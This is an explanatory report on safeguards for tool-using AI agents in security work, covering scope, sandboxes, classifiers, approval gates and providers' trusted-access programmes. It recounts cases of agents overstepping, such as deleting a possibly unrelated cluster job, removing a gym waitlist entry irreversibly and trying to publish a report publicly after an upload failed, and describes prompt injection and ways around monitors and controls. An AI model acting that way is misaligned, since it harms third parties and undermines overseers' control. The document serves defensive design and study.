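# Safeguards for AI Systems That Use Tools in Security Work, and How to Explain Them Publicly

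## What changes when a model can act

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Companies have connected them to software that runs commands, scans code, opens web pages and logs in to other systems, and security teams now give them work that people used to do. Safeguards are the limits that developers and customers place on these models. A chatbot's safeguards mostly determine which questions it answers. A model that can act also needs limits on which machines it can reach and rules about whose permission it needs.

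Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, observe that harm from chatbots often comes through people who act on what the model wrote, for example by deploying malicious code. Systems that act can cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website. NIST, the US national standards agency, sought public comment on the security of these systems in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among commenters that these systems bring new security threats, and that the basic principles of computer security still apply but need adapting.

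### From a request to a command and back

A model cannot run anything by itself, so it acts by emitting a tool call, a structured request to run something outside itself, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), a web request or a file edit. The tool call is still text, in a fixed format that software called the harness can read. The harness passes the model's tool calls on, returns the results and applies limits.

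*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the model may do without asking, the current folder and, last, the user's message. The tool list includes a shell tool, with fields for a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The harness then sends the prompt to the model.

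The model can now reply with a final message or a tool call. Here it replies with a tool call, a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model then chooses its next step, perhaps an edit to the file. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model replies with a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

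The closing message may be one line long ("I added a diagram"), which is a poor record of what happened. As Bolin points out, a software agent's main output is often the code it changed on the machine. The loop also matters a great deal for security, because whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. A web page or file written by a stranger therefore becomes part of what the model uses to choose its next action.

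An agent is a model that makes tool calls in a loop, using each result to choose the next step. Sources use the word differently. Bolin sometimes applies it to the harness, while NIST calls the model and the software around it an "AI agent system" and restricts its questions to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Staufer and colleagues included an agent in their survey only if it could make at least three tool calls on its own and had write access to a computer.

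### Why security work is hard to sort

A security workflow is a task such as reviewing code for flaws, finding vulnerabilities, attacking a system with its owner's consent to test its defences, or responding to a break-in. Nearly all of this work is dual-use, meaning useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes models whose growing capabilities can strengthen defences and also speed up attacks.

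Providers still try to separate requests their models should help with from those they should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test with 61 requests that the company's coding agent should refuse and 61 that it should help with. The agent should refuse to write malware. It should help with running network reconnaissance tools and testing websites for vulnerabilities, though someone attacking a website would want both. Anthropic also distinguishes searching for flaws in source code, which it regards as mostly defenders' work, from searching for them in compiled programs, which attackers without the source code more often need to do. This distinction is based on who usually makes each request, and the company concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program.

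Whether an action is acceptable usually depends on permission. The scope of a task is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. A professional tester works from an agreed scope, often a list of addresses and permitted techniques. Running a command against a server on that list is routine, but running the same command against another owner's server may be a crime, because computer-misuse laws in many countries depend on whether the owner authorised the access.

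A valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent could do there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, starts from this point.

### One question about one web server

Suppose a company sells goods through its own website. Somebody has just published a flaw in common web-server software, and an engineer at the company asks an AI assistant whether the company's server has the flaw.

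When the model only explains, it describes the flaw, names the affected software releases and tells the engineer where to find the release number. If the explanation is wrong, the engineer may lose an afternoon or, worse, leave the flaw unfixed. But the model has not accessed any server, and a person decides what to do next.

When the assistant has a command-line tool, the model can make a tool call that sends one harmless request to the company's server. The harness runs the call, the reply contains the release number, and the model reports that the server needs an update. This answer is better than the explanation because it is based on the server's actual state. The company owns the server and asked for the check.

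Finally, suppose the model sends the same harmless request to a server outside its scope, such as a supplier's machine that hosts the shop's payment page and whose address appeared in an earlier result. The request breaks nothing, but the supplier never agreed to it. The supplier's staff may find it in their logs and have to treat it as the start of an attack. The shop may also have breached a contract or, depending on the country and the request, the law.

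The out-of-scope command differs from the authorised one by a single address. Nobody can tell which address is in scope without the list of what each owner has permitted. A safeguard that judges only the wording of a request therefore lacks the most important information, which is whether the owner has given permission.

Four parties have a stake in that stray request. The model provider trains and runs the model. The product builder writes the harness and decides which tools the model gets. The customer, here the shop, connects the agent to its systems and gives it credentials. The supplier owns a system that the agent might access.

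One firm can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both provider and builder for Codex, although Bolin says the harness can also work with other services that support the same interface. Many builders use a model they did not train. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families.

Responsibility for security depends on who runs the harness. In OpenAI's account, a customer that runs an agent on its own infrastructure manages the credentials and access controls. When the provider runs the harness, it takes on much of the responsibility for securing the service, but the customer still decides which data and systems the agent may use and when a person must approve an action. OpenAI has an obvious interest in how this responsibility is divided. The division is sensible, but it covers only parties with a contract. The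 supplier has no contract, can't adjust any settings and receives no requests for approval.

### Three routes to the wrong server

The user could have caused the stray request by misusing the agent. The engineer, or someone who stole the engineer's password, might want to know whether the supplier is vulnerable and tell the agent that the supplier has agreed. The agent often can't check this.

An outsider could also be responsible. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, in order to redirect the agent. Anthropic gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack succeeds, the agent follows the hidden instruction as though it came from the user. The attacker does not have to pick a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. NIST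 calls such attacks "agent hijacking" when they lead an agent to take harmful actions. On the shop's website, the hidden text might be in a customer review that the agent reads while it examines the server, through no fault of the engineer.

An agent may also overstep by sending a request nobody asked for, because the supplier's server looks relevant to the question it has to answer. OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave (2025) gives the simple example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". In a subtler example from OpenAI's enterprise guide, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent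 that job.

To the supplier, all of these look like one unexpected request in a log, but their remedies have little in common. Checking customers' identities may deter misuse, but it does nothing about hidden text that an honest customer's agent reads. Training a model to ignore hidden text doesn't help when the user is the attacker, and neither measure stops an agent that oversteps while trying to be useful. Evidence about one route is therefore of little use in judging the others, and published documents tend to treat them separately. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), on an early agent that worked through a web browser, had a heading for each.

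| Source of harm | OpenAI, Operator | Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5.1 | NIST, request for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| User misuses the agent | Harmful tasks | Malicious use of agents | Cyberattack misuse left out of the request |
| Outsider redirects it | Prompt injections | Prompt injection risk | Attacks through data the model reads |
| Agent oversteps unprompted | Model mistakes | Alignment assessment | Harmful behaviour of uncompromised models |

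The match is rough. NIST also lists tampering before release, through poisoned training data or deliberately planted backdoors. OpenAI groups misunderstood instructions with malicious websites, because both leave the assistant pursuing the wrong objective, and lists execution errors separately. Real cases can also fit more than one row. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than another of its models, Claude Opus 5. A user who lies about the supplier's consent is misusing the agent, and the lie works partly because the model accepts such claims too easily.

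### What a system card is for

Most of the headings in that table come from system cards, which are providers' public reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. These reports have grown long. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters on cybersecurity, agent safety and the model's own conduct, along with much that is unrelated to security work. Some cards also describe a product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the agent's tools, including a terminal with limited network access, which gives readers some idea of what the agent could reach.

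Cards need careful reading because the same model can come with different safeguards. Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is open to general users and has stronger restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. The November versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the 5.1 card, Anthropic ran the coding-agent test described above without the additional safeguards that may apply in the finished product. The company discloses this, but a reader who treats the score as a measure of the product's behaviour will misjudge the product.

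System cards have several kinds of readers. Product builders need to know what the model will do inside their own harness, and a customer's security team wants to know what it still has to control. Outside critics read the cards too. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the newest Anthropic card chapter by chapter within two days of the release and complained that the company had not made clear what biology result would have crossed its next risk threshold. For readers who want less detail, OpenAI publishes a shorter safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model that points to the full card.

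Even a very long card leaves a gap in the web-server case, because whether an agent can reach the supplier's machine depends on the builder's harness and the shop's network settings, and the model's provider may know neither. This raises two questions. Which safeguards should a provider document, given that it controls only some of them? And how should it explain them so that a customer, a critic and the owner of a downstream server can each judge how much protection they offer? NIST sought public comment on versions of both, asking what documentation would help firms that build on someone else's model and which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities.

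## Why actions need different controls from text

When a text filter misses something harmful in a chatbot's answer, a person still has to act on the answer before it causes harm. That makes the reader a safeguard that developers didn't have to build. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued with partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, distinguishes agentic from generative AI on this basis, because an agent can act without a person stepping in.

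A tool call takes effect when the harness runs it, often before anyone has read it. Some effects are permanent, and some affect people who had no part in the task. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a customer's AI assistant that made changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Screening the customer's request for harmful wording would not have prevented this, because a request to book a gym class is harmless. A useful control would have limited which bookings the assistant could change.

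OpenAI recommends that companies work out the most serious effect each agent they deploy can complete before someone else has to make a decision. Reading data counts as an effect. In OpenAI's example, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, and a person approves each reply before it goes out. This approval limits what the agent can send in replies, but the agent has already read the customers' records and may have another permitted way to disclose them.

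### What the text of a command leaves out

Many harmful outcomes result from steps that nobody would block individually. A support agent needs to read customer data and may also need to send email, but an agent that can do both could leak the data. OpenAI lists this combination as one to test for, along with a shell with unrestricted network access, which can bypass the controls on more specialised tools.

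The web-server check could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent reads a configuration file, finds the supplier's address and a password in it, and tries the password. The agent's job includes reading configuration files and testing logins on the shop's own machines, but this sequence ends with an unauthorised login to another company's server. A safeguard that reviews each step alone would allow the file read and could judge the login only by its address.

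Even a single command may not show what it will do. Coding agents routinely install packages and run tests, and both can start other programs that don't appear in the command. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, which describes six months of test attacks by the company's security team, warns that models reviewing such commands tend to accept them because they are so ordinary.

Like the request to the supplier, the text of a command doesn't show whether there is consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user typed "cancel my job" to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was well formed, but the job could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*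 (2026) points out that the same code upload can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it goes to the team's private repository or a public one. Claude Code's automatic check now looks up the destination before the upload runs.

*Kairos* (2026), a design for a security layer around agents, argues that a check forced to allow or refuse every action immediately will block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. This is because whether an action is authorised often depends on where the instruction came from, which the check can only estimate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can fully specify in advance.

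Kairos makes this choice easier by delaying some effects. The agent edits a copy of a file and continues as though the edit were real, but the actual file changes only if the security layer later releases the edit. This doesn't work for the request to the supplier's server. The agent needs the server's real reply, so the decision has to be made before the request is sent.

| | Control on text | Control on actions |
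|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A request or an answer | A proposed action, its target and the access it uses |
| When it must work | Before a person uses the words | Before the effect, because there may be no later chance |
| What information it needs | Topic, wording and apparent purpose | Owner, scope, destination and the state of the system |
| Who can apply it | Mostly the model provider | Provider, product builder, customer and the affected system's owner |
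| Cost of a miss | Harmful information that somebody may use | A changed, damaged or exposed system, perhaps a third party's |
| Cost of a wrong block | An unanswered question | A stalled or half-finished job |
| Typical blind spot | A harmless request that leads to an unauthorised action | Harmful work that stays within the permitted access |

### The safeguards outside the model

A developer can instruct a model to stay in scope, and the instruction may well help, but the model receives it as text in the same prompt as everything the agent reads later. NVIDIA's testers routinely defeated defences of this kind, including second models that judged the first one's inputs or outputs. NVIDIA concludes that the main controls must sit where the model cannot influence them. The company offers a sandbox product, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike are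 among the companies that want at least one deterministic layer outside the model, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of the comments sent to NIST. A deterministic layer is software that always makes the same decision on the same input.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks an agent can reach. The operating system or virtual-machine software enforces those limits whatever the model outputs. If the shop's agent can reach only one folder of scripts, a mistaken delete command can delete only that folder. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything.

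A sandbox can't evaluate what happens inside it, and it doesn't protect data or passwords that the customer puts there. It can also fail unnoticed. Feng, Kim and colleagues studied 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) and found that many showed users that a sandbox was in place, but few showed whether it was still intact.

Outbound network limits restrict which outside addresses an agent's environment may contact. In the strict version, a firewall or similar device that the agent cannot reconfigure blocks every address except those on a short list. This safeguard deals most directly with the stray request to the supplier, which it blocks if the list contains only the shop's server.

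However, the list doesn't restrict the agent's purpose in contacting an address. Suppose the agent must also contact the supplier's payment page to confirm that customers can check out. The supplier's address must be on the list, and a rule based on addresses can't distinguish a checkout test from a search for vulnerabilities. Data can also leak through permitted channels. Network limits slowed NVIDIA's testers and made their attacks less reliable, but the testers still got passwords and keys out through the agent's chat window.

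Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In practice, this mostly means restricting credentials. OpenAI describes a system in which each task starts with a token tied to the user and the agent. The harness exchanges this token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works on one resource. The customer's identity system issues the credential, and the resource checks it. OpenAI and NVIDIA advise keeping lasting secrets out of the model's prompt. NVIDIA also advises keeping them out of the environment where the agent runs commands, since the agent could read them there.

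Least privilege reduces the damage from theft and error, but an agent can still misuse the access its task requires. Least privilege also doesn't restrict actions that need no credential. Anyone on the internet can ask a public web server for its release number, so limiting an agent's credentials would not stop a stray request.

Tool permissions are rules, usually enforced by the harness, about which tools an agent may use and how. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent may open a draft change to a program but may not merge it into the real code. The right rule often depends on the person. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a product that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for one who never wants to share passport details.

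Permissions can also be far broader than they look. A user who lets an agent run any Python program has allowed nearly everything, because a Python program can do most of what a shell can. Claude Code ignores such blanket rules while automatic review is on, since they would let commands skip the review. A permission can also grow after it is approved. A connection to another service might be read-only when the customer approves it but gain write access in a later update, so OpenAI advises blocking new functions until somebody has reviewed them.

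With an approval step, the harness blocks an action until a person consents to it. The person supplies knowledge that the software lacks, such as whether the supplier agreed to a test. Approval works best when actions are rare and serious, and when the request states the action's effect and destination. Its weakness is that it depends on the person paying attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, which doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests are for harmless commands. But when Anthropic showed paid testers a plainly dangerous command, fewer than one in seven refused it.

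Pausing for approval can fail to stop every action. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports tests of six open-source frameworks for building agents. In all five that can ask for approval before an action, a parallel action from the same step could run while the request was waiting. The approval button doesn't show whether this has happened, so an operator who thought the whole job was on hold could click "reject" after part of it had already run. In more realistic tests, models usually made their changes one at a time, so the flaw may seldom appear in ordinary work.

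In automatic review, a separate model called a classifier decides whether a proposed action can run. In Claude Code, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of earlier tool calls, which could contain hidden instructions.

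The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower pass that reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged consent. For example, it treated the vague instruction "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite a repository's history. Anthropic has not found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Removing tool results also causes a problem, because the classifier then can't check whether the agent found a job's name in a list or made it up. OpenAI treats a model's review as advice and says it should never be the only protection against an effect that must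 not happen automatically.

Logs record what an agent did, so people can investigate its actions. They also provide data for monitoring, the automated inspection of an agent's actions and available reasoning, which can alert people or stop the agent automatically. Logs alone don't limit what an agent can do. For agents in cyber defence, ASD (2026) pairs logging with live monitoring and a way to interrupt the agent.

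OpenAI's minimum log covers who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approvals, and the result. The harness and the systems it connects to each hold part of this record. A harness log may show why the agent sent a request, while a network log shows that the request went out. The supplier would want both, and also to know whether the request succeeded or a control blocked it. But logs can contain private data, and an action that bypasses the logging system leaves a gap that may be hard to spot.

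A stop mechanism halts an agent and, ideally, withdraws its access. OpenAI stresses that these are separate steps. Ending a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. Khan found frameworks in which an action took effect after the software had reported the job as cancelled or timed out. A stop mechanism also cannot recall a request that has already reached the supplier. Feng and colleagues note that a good stop control has to determine what happens to an action already in progress.

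### Why every route must pass through the check

Operating-system designers faced a similar problem decades ago, when many people began to share one computer. On a modern machine, an ordinary program can't read the disk or use the network by itself. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel carries out the request or refuses it. Security engineers use the term "reference monitor" for the part that checks these requests. It must resist tampering, be small enough to test thoroughly, and check every access, a requirement called complete mediation.

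In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) apply this design to agents. They treat the model as an untrusted user, the harness as the kernel, and tools as system calls. Just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its users type, an agent's limits should hold even when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. None of the four popular agents they examined met this standard. In all of them, the code that controlled access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so no protected kernel separated the two.

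An agent can get around a control on one tool by using another. Suppose the shop stops the agent's browser from contacting the supplier but leaves the shell unrestricted. The agent can still send the same request from the command line. It needs no bad intent to do this, because agents often try another method when one fails. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but automatic review blocked the attempt. Pirch and colleagues therefore want the same outbound limits on browsers, email, messaging and shell commands.

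*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) turns this into a checklist of routes. Besides files, shells and networks, it covers code repositories, the agent's stored memory and package installation. For each route, it calls for the builder to test that the obvious ways around the check fail. If a route stays open, the design's guarantee does not cover that route.

Complete mediation also applies over time. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) calls for a check at every attempt, because passing once should not entitle an agent to pass again. For example, a professional security test may have an agreed end time, after which a command that was allowed earlier may be unauthorised.

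*AgentBouncer* (2026) moves the check down to system calls. One tool call can start a program that opens many files and connections, and AgentBouncer intercepts each of these operations before the kernel performs it. It can block one hidden operation and let the rest of the program continue, which a check on the command's text cannot do. It also saves time by reusing its decisions for the rest of the run, but this is safe only if the permissions do not change in the meantime. When its ready-made rules do not cover a request, it uses a language model to decide, so those decisions have the same weaknesses as other automatic review.

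To fix pauses that let actions through, Khan proposes a gate outside the agent framework that holds every action until somebody decides whether to allow it. The gate blocked all the failures Khan had measured, but it works only if every action goes through it. Ensuring this is the hard part, and it is the responsibility of whoever connects the tools.

Even with full coverage, a checker enforces only the rules that somebody wrote. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, comes with a mathematically verified checker, and its documentation plainly describes what can still go wrong. The checker cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy, and if a directory it relies on returns a wrong address, it will use that address. In the shop's case, an inventory that lists the supplier's machine as the shop's own would be enough to let the request through.

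### The arithmetic of layers

Since every safeguard has gaps, security teams use several at once. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and that the misses are independent, so that getting past one layer makes an action no more likely to get past another. The share that passes all three is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that all three layers depend on one component, such as a settings file, and that a fault in it disables all of them 5% of the time. During a fault, every harmful action gets through. The rest of the time, 0.1% gets through. The combined miss rate is

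(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is roughly fifty times worse, even though each layer works as well as before whenever it is running. Better layers would hardly help, because even if each missed only 5%, the total miss rate would still be slightly above 5%. Cutting the shared fault from 5% to 1% of the time would lower the total to about 1.1%.

These figures are invented, and real layers are rarely fully independent or wholly dependent on one part. But shared dependencies are easy to find. Pirch and colleagues describe agents in which the model, the tools and the file controls all run inside one zone of trust. NVIDIA warns against letting an agent edit the configuration of its own environment, which could weaken several controls at once. Two reviewing models may be misled by the same story. The scope list is a less obvious shared dependency. If the firewall, the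 tool permissions and the automatic review all use the shop's faulty inventory, all three will allow the request to the supplier every time.

Anthropic designed Claude Code's defences against prompt injection with this problem in mind. A detector scans incoming material for hidden instructions and warns the agent. The classifier that reviews actions never receives that material, so text that misled the agent can't directly mislead the classifier. This is a sensible way to make the two layers less alike, although both still rely on Anthropic's models. A customer-run firewall would have less in common with either.

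Attackers can also try repeatedly. If safeguards miss 0.1% of attacks, an attacker who sends a thousand emails with hidden instructions can expect about one success. Adding layers also blocks more legitimate actions. Three layers that each independently block 1% of legitimate actions will together block about 3%, and an agent may take hundreds of actions in a session. OpenAI cautions that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people towards less secure tools.

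### What text controls can still do

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful tasks, and classifiers can block a request before the model starts on it, so either can stop a harmful task before any tool runs. This matters most when the user is the attacker. Someone who wants malware can run a coding agent in a sandbox on a private computer. Even an excellent sandbox only protects that computer while the agent writes the malware, and the user can then copy the finished program out. The user also approves the agent's actions, sets its permissions, holds the credentials and controls the stop button. The only safeguards outside the user's control are those the provider runs, such as refusals, classifiers and checks on who may use the less restricted models.

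A purpose that is clear from a request can also be hard to see in the separate actions. "Build a copy of this bank's login page and save the passwords" is easy to recognise as harmful, but the same project looks much like ordinary web development when it is spread over forty file edits.

Training also helps honest users. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, attacks with hidden instructions succeeded 0.09% of the time against its latest models with the additional safeguards switched off. The evaluators had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks aimed at the newer ones might succeed more often. NVIDIA's testers had doubts about relying on models, but they still found refusals a nuisance because they had to manipulate or restart the session when an agent began to refuse.

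Isolation does not prevent misuse within the permitted scope. Suppose the shop authorises an agent to test its web server, and the agent runs a heavy scan at noon on the busiest day of the year. The address is on the list, the credentials are valid and the tool is allowed. The scan can still take the shop offline unless the owner has written a rule about timing or the model pauses for confirmation.

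## What providers say about access and blocked requests

When the user is the attacker, only the provider can decide what the model will do and for whom. Providers restrict all users by default, then relax some restrictions through trusted access programmes for users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic explains in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that security skills are dual-use, so its general models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", while vetted professionals can apply for more access.

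### How Anthropic screens requests

Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter screening. While a model processes a request, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, that represent the text it has processed. A probe is a small detector for patterns in those numbers, such as those that tend to appear when somebody asks for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and Anthropic uses one to screen all traffic. A slower and more thorough classifier then checks whatever the probe flags. If the classifier also flags the request, a weaker model takes over.

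A false alarm by the probe only leads the classifier to examine the exchange, so Anthropic can make the probe oversensitive. A miss is more serious, because the classifier never examines an exchange that the probe lets through. In a post about the safeguards on Fable 5, the first public version, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring as further layers of protection.

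This classifier checks whether the work is too dangerous to offer to the general public, whereas the one in Claude Code's automatic review checks whether the user authorised an action.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic found in June that this fallback left Fable 5 performing much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. An attacker or defender who triggers the cybersecurity safeguards therefore gets no more help than Opus 4.8 can give.

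Rerouting is kinder to users than refusal because people with harmless questions still get an answer. But if the safeguards trigger partway through an agent's job, a different model presumably chooses the next step, with the same tools and credentials. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 happened while the fallback model was running. A safeguard against misuse can therefore put a less robust model in control of the tools.

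Safeguards can also lower a model's performance on ordinary work. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. The gap may have narrowed since. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the current model, lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a related test of scientific tasks. Because the tests differ, the comparison is only suggestive.

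### Which security work stays open to everyone

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It published the list for Fable 5 and warned that the boundaries could change.

| Class | Examples | Treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing malware, ransomware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attack testing, developing exploits, escaping from virtual machines | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
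| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, patching, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Not meant to block, though mistakes happen |

The prohibited class includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they have a high potential for harm and are common in real attacks. For the high-risk class, the company concedes that the deciding factors are who is doing the work and who authorized it. Fable's classifiers can't determine either, so they block the work.

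Many blocks in the lower two classes are deliberate. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe, and it calls the harmless requests caught this way a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

In the web-server example, reading the release number from the company's own server probably counts as scanning a public system, which is low-risk dual use. Fable might therefore do the check or hand it to Opus 4.8. The stray request to the supplier is in the same class, so the classifier would treat it the same way.

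Anthropic has loosened its rules since the summer. It designed Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. With Fable 5.1, it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, though it kept a wide safety margin because the model was more capable. The company said Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but would still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

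Fable 5.2 still blocks attack testing and exploit generation. Pogorelec reports that it blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing across three Anthropic products. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page with the current rules for trusted access, lists code review, patching known issues and triaging security alerts as work anyone can do with the general models.

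### Who can get fewer restrictions

The Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Every tier includes Mythos and the newer Opus and Sonnet models, and higher tiers relax more of the models' cyber safeguards.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised attack testing, exploit development | Authorised attack testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
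| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants also need evidence of their work. For an established testing firm, a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability is enough. A smaller firm without such proof needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted report or client reference. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation together with the US government.

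Applicants must also attest to their security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and the replacement of API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, authentication must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer be allowed. Red Team applicants must also have outbound network controls, background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Making these controls a condition of access is sensible because Anthropic can't install them for its customers, but it still relies on customers to report them truthfully.

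The same limit applies to permission. An in-house red team, which attacks its own organisation's systems to test them, must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But the programme page doesn't describe any check by Anthropic on individual targets. Anthropic therefore learns a good deal about who the shop's testers are when it approves them, but not that the supplier's server is out of scope. A vetted tester who copies the wrong address will meet fewer obstacles than an anonymous one.

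Even in the highest tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. This list is shorter than the prohibited class for Fable 5 and doesn't mention malware or evading detection, which a realistic test may require. Anthropic's general usage policy still applies. An earlier version of the programme covered only Opus and Sonnet, and did not let customers unlock prohibited uses through the ordinary application.

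A customer's subscription determines how narrowly it can assign access. Enterprise administrators can assign a tier to particular roles, and Anthropic advises them to treat that tier like any other privileged access. On the smaller Team plan, approval covers every user, including people who do no security work, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of least privilege.

OpenAI's trusted-access programme is called Daybreak, and its tiers are Blue and Red. The names come from security exercises, in which a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it with permission. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and uses hardware passkeys, physical devices that hold the secret needed to sign in. Someone who steals only a user's password therefore can't get into the account. Passkeys don't prevent misuse by an approved person, or stop an agent from going beyond what it was allowed to do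 after an honest person has signed in.

### Models that anyone can download

All these arrangements depend on requests passing through the provider's computers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer can still screen requests and check identities on its own service, but a private copy has no such screening unless its operator adds it, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. The copy keeps the model's refusal training, though a skilled user can weaken it by training the model further.

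The Chinese company Moonshot therefore removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before release, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November.

The reduction is modest. The model fails about twice as many of the test's tasks as before, but it still completes four out of five, while its predecessor completed only 33%. Removing attack material also leaves general programming skill in place, and finding flaws depends heavily on that skill. A determined user could try to teach the model the removed material again.

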